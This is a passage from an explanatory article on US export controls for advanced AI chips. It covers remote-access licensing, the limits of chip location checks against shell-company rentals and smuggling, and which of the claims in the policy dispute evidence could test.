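Location checks can't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips are where they should be. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, Shepardson and Freifeld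 report, citing Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council. That requirement would be harder for a later administration to undo than the rule, because Congress would have to repeal the law.

Chinese companies appear to depend heavily on rented chips. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips. The sources may have an interest in the outcome, but their account suggests that the rule affects more than a marginal source of computing power.

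Officials would have to enforce the rule with contracts, payment records and checks on who owns each customer. A Chinese company could rent through a foreign shell company, much as the buyer in the Malaysian case bought chips through one. Attestation wouldn't expose the arrangement, because the chip's report doesn't identify the customer. The rule may increase smuggling, since a company that can no longer rent chips abroad has more reason to get its own.

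### What a trial could settle

Several of the claims on both sides are predictions that evidence could test.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Location checks create new security holes | Outside experts examine the firmware and try to break in |
| The checks reveal what customers are computing | Researchers record everything the software sends |
| Companies can't run the checks on a large scale | Nvidia publishes error rates from its fleet software |
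| Foreign customers will buy Chinese chips instead | Analysts compare orders before and after the checks become compulsory |
| Capable smugglers will evade the checks | A paid team tries to move chips without detection |

The test of customers' behaviour would be the least conclusive. A buyer might leave Nvidia because of location checks, new export restrictions, price or pressure from its own government, and sales figures wouldn't distinguish between these reasons. A study could compare companies covered by Nvidia's new requirement with similar companies that aren't, but neoclouds and large cloud companies differ in many other ways.

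Other disagreements are about what governments should do, and experiments can't settle them. They include how many false accusations are acceptable for each smuggling ring that BIS breaks up, and whether the US government should hold a list of the world's AI chips. People who agree that a check works can still disagree about whether a future Congress would misuse it.

People also disagree about the export controls themselves. Huang told senators that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary. Supporters of the controls think such sales help a rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the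 US government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

The defence bill would strengthen that policy, because another of its three chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Smuggled Blackwells would probably stay valuable during that time, so there would be more smuggling for location checks to detect. If a later administration licensed the same chips for sale, many buyers who now use smugglers could order from Nvidia.
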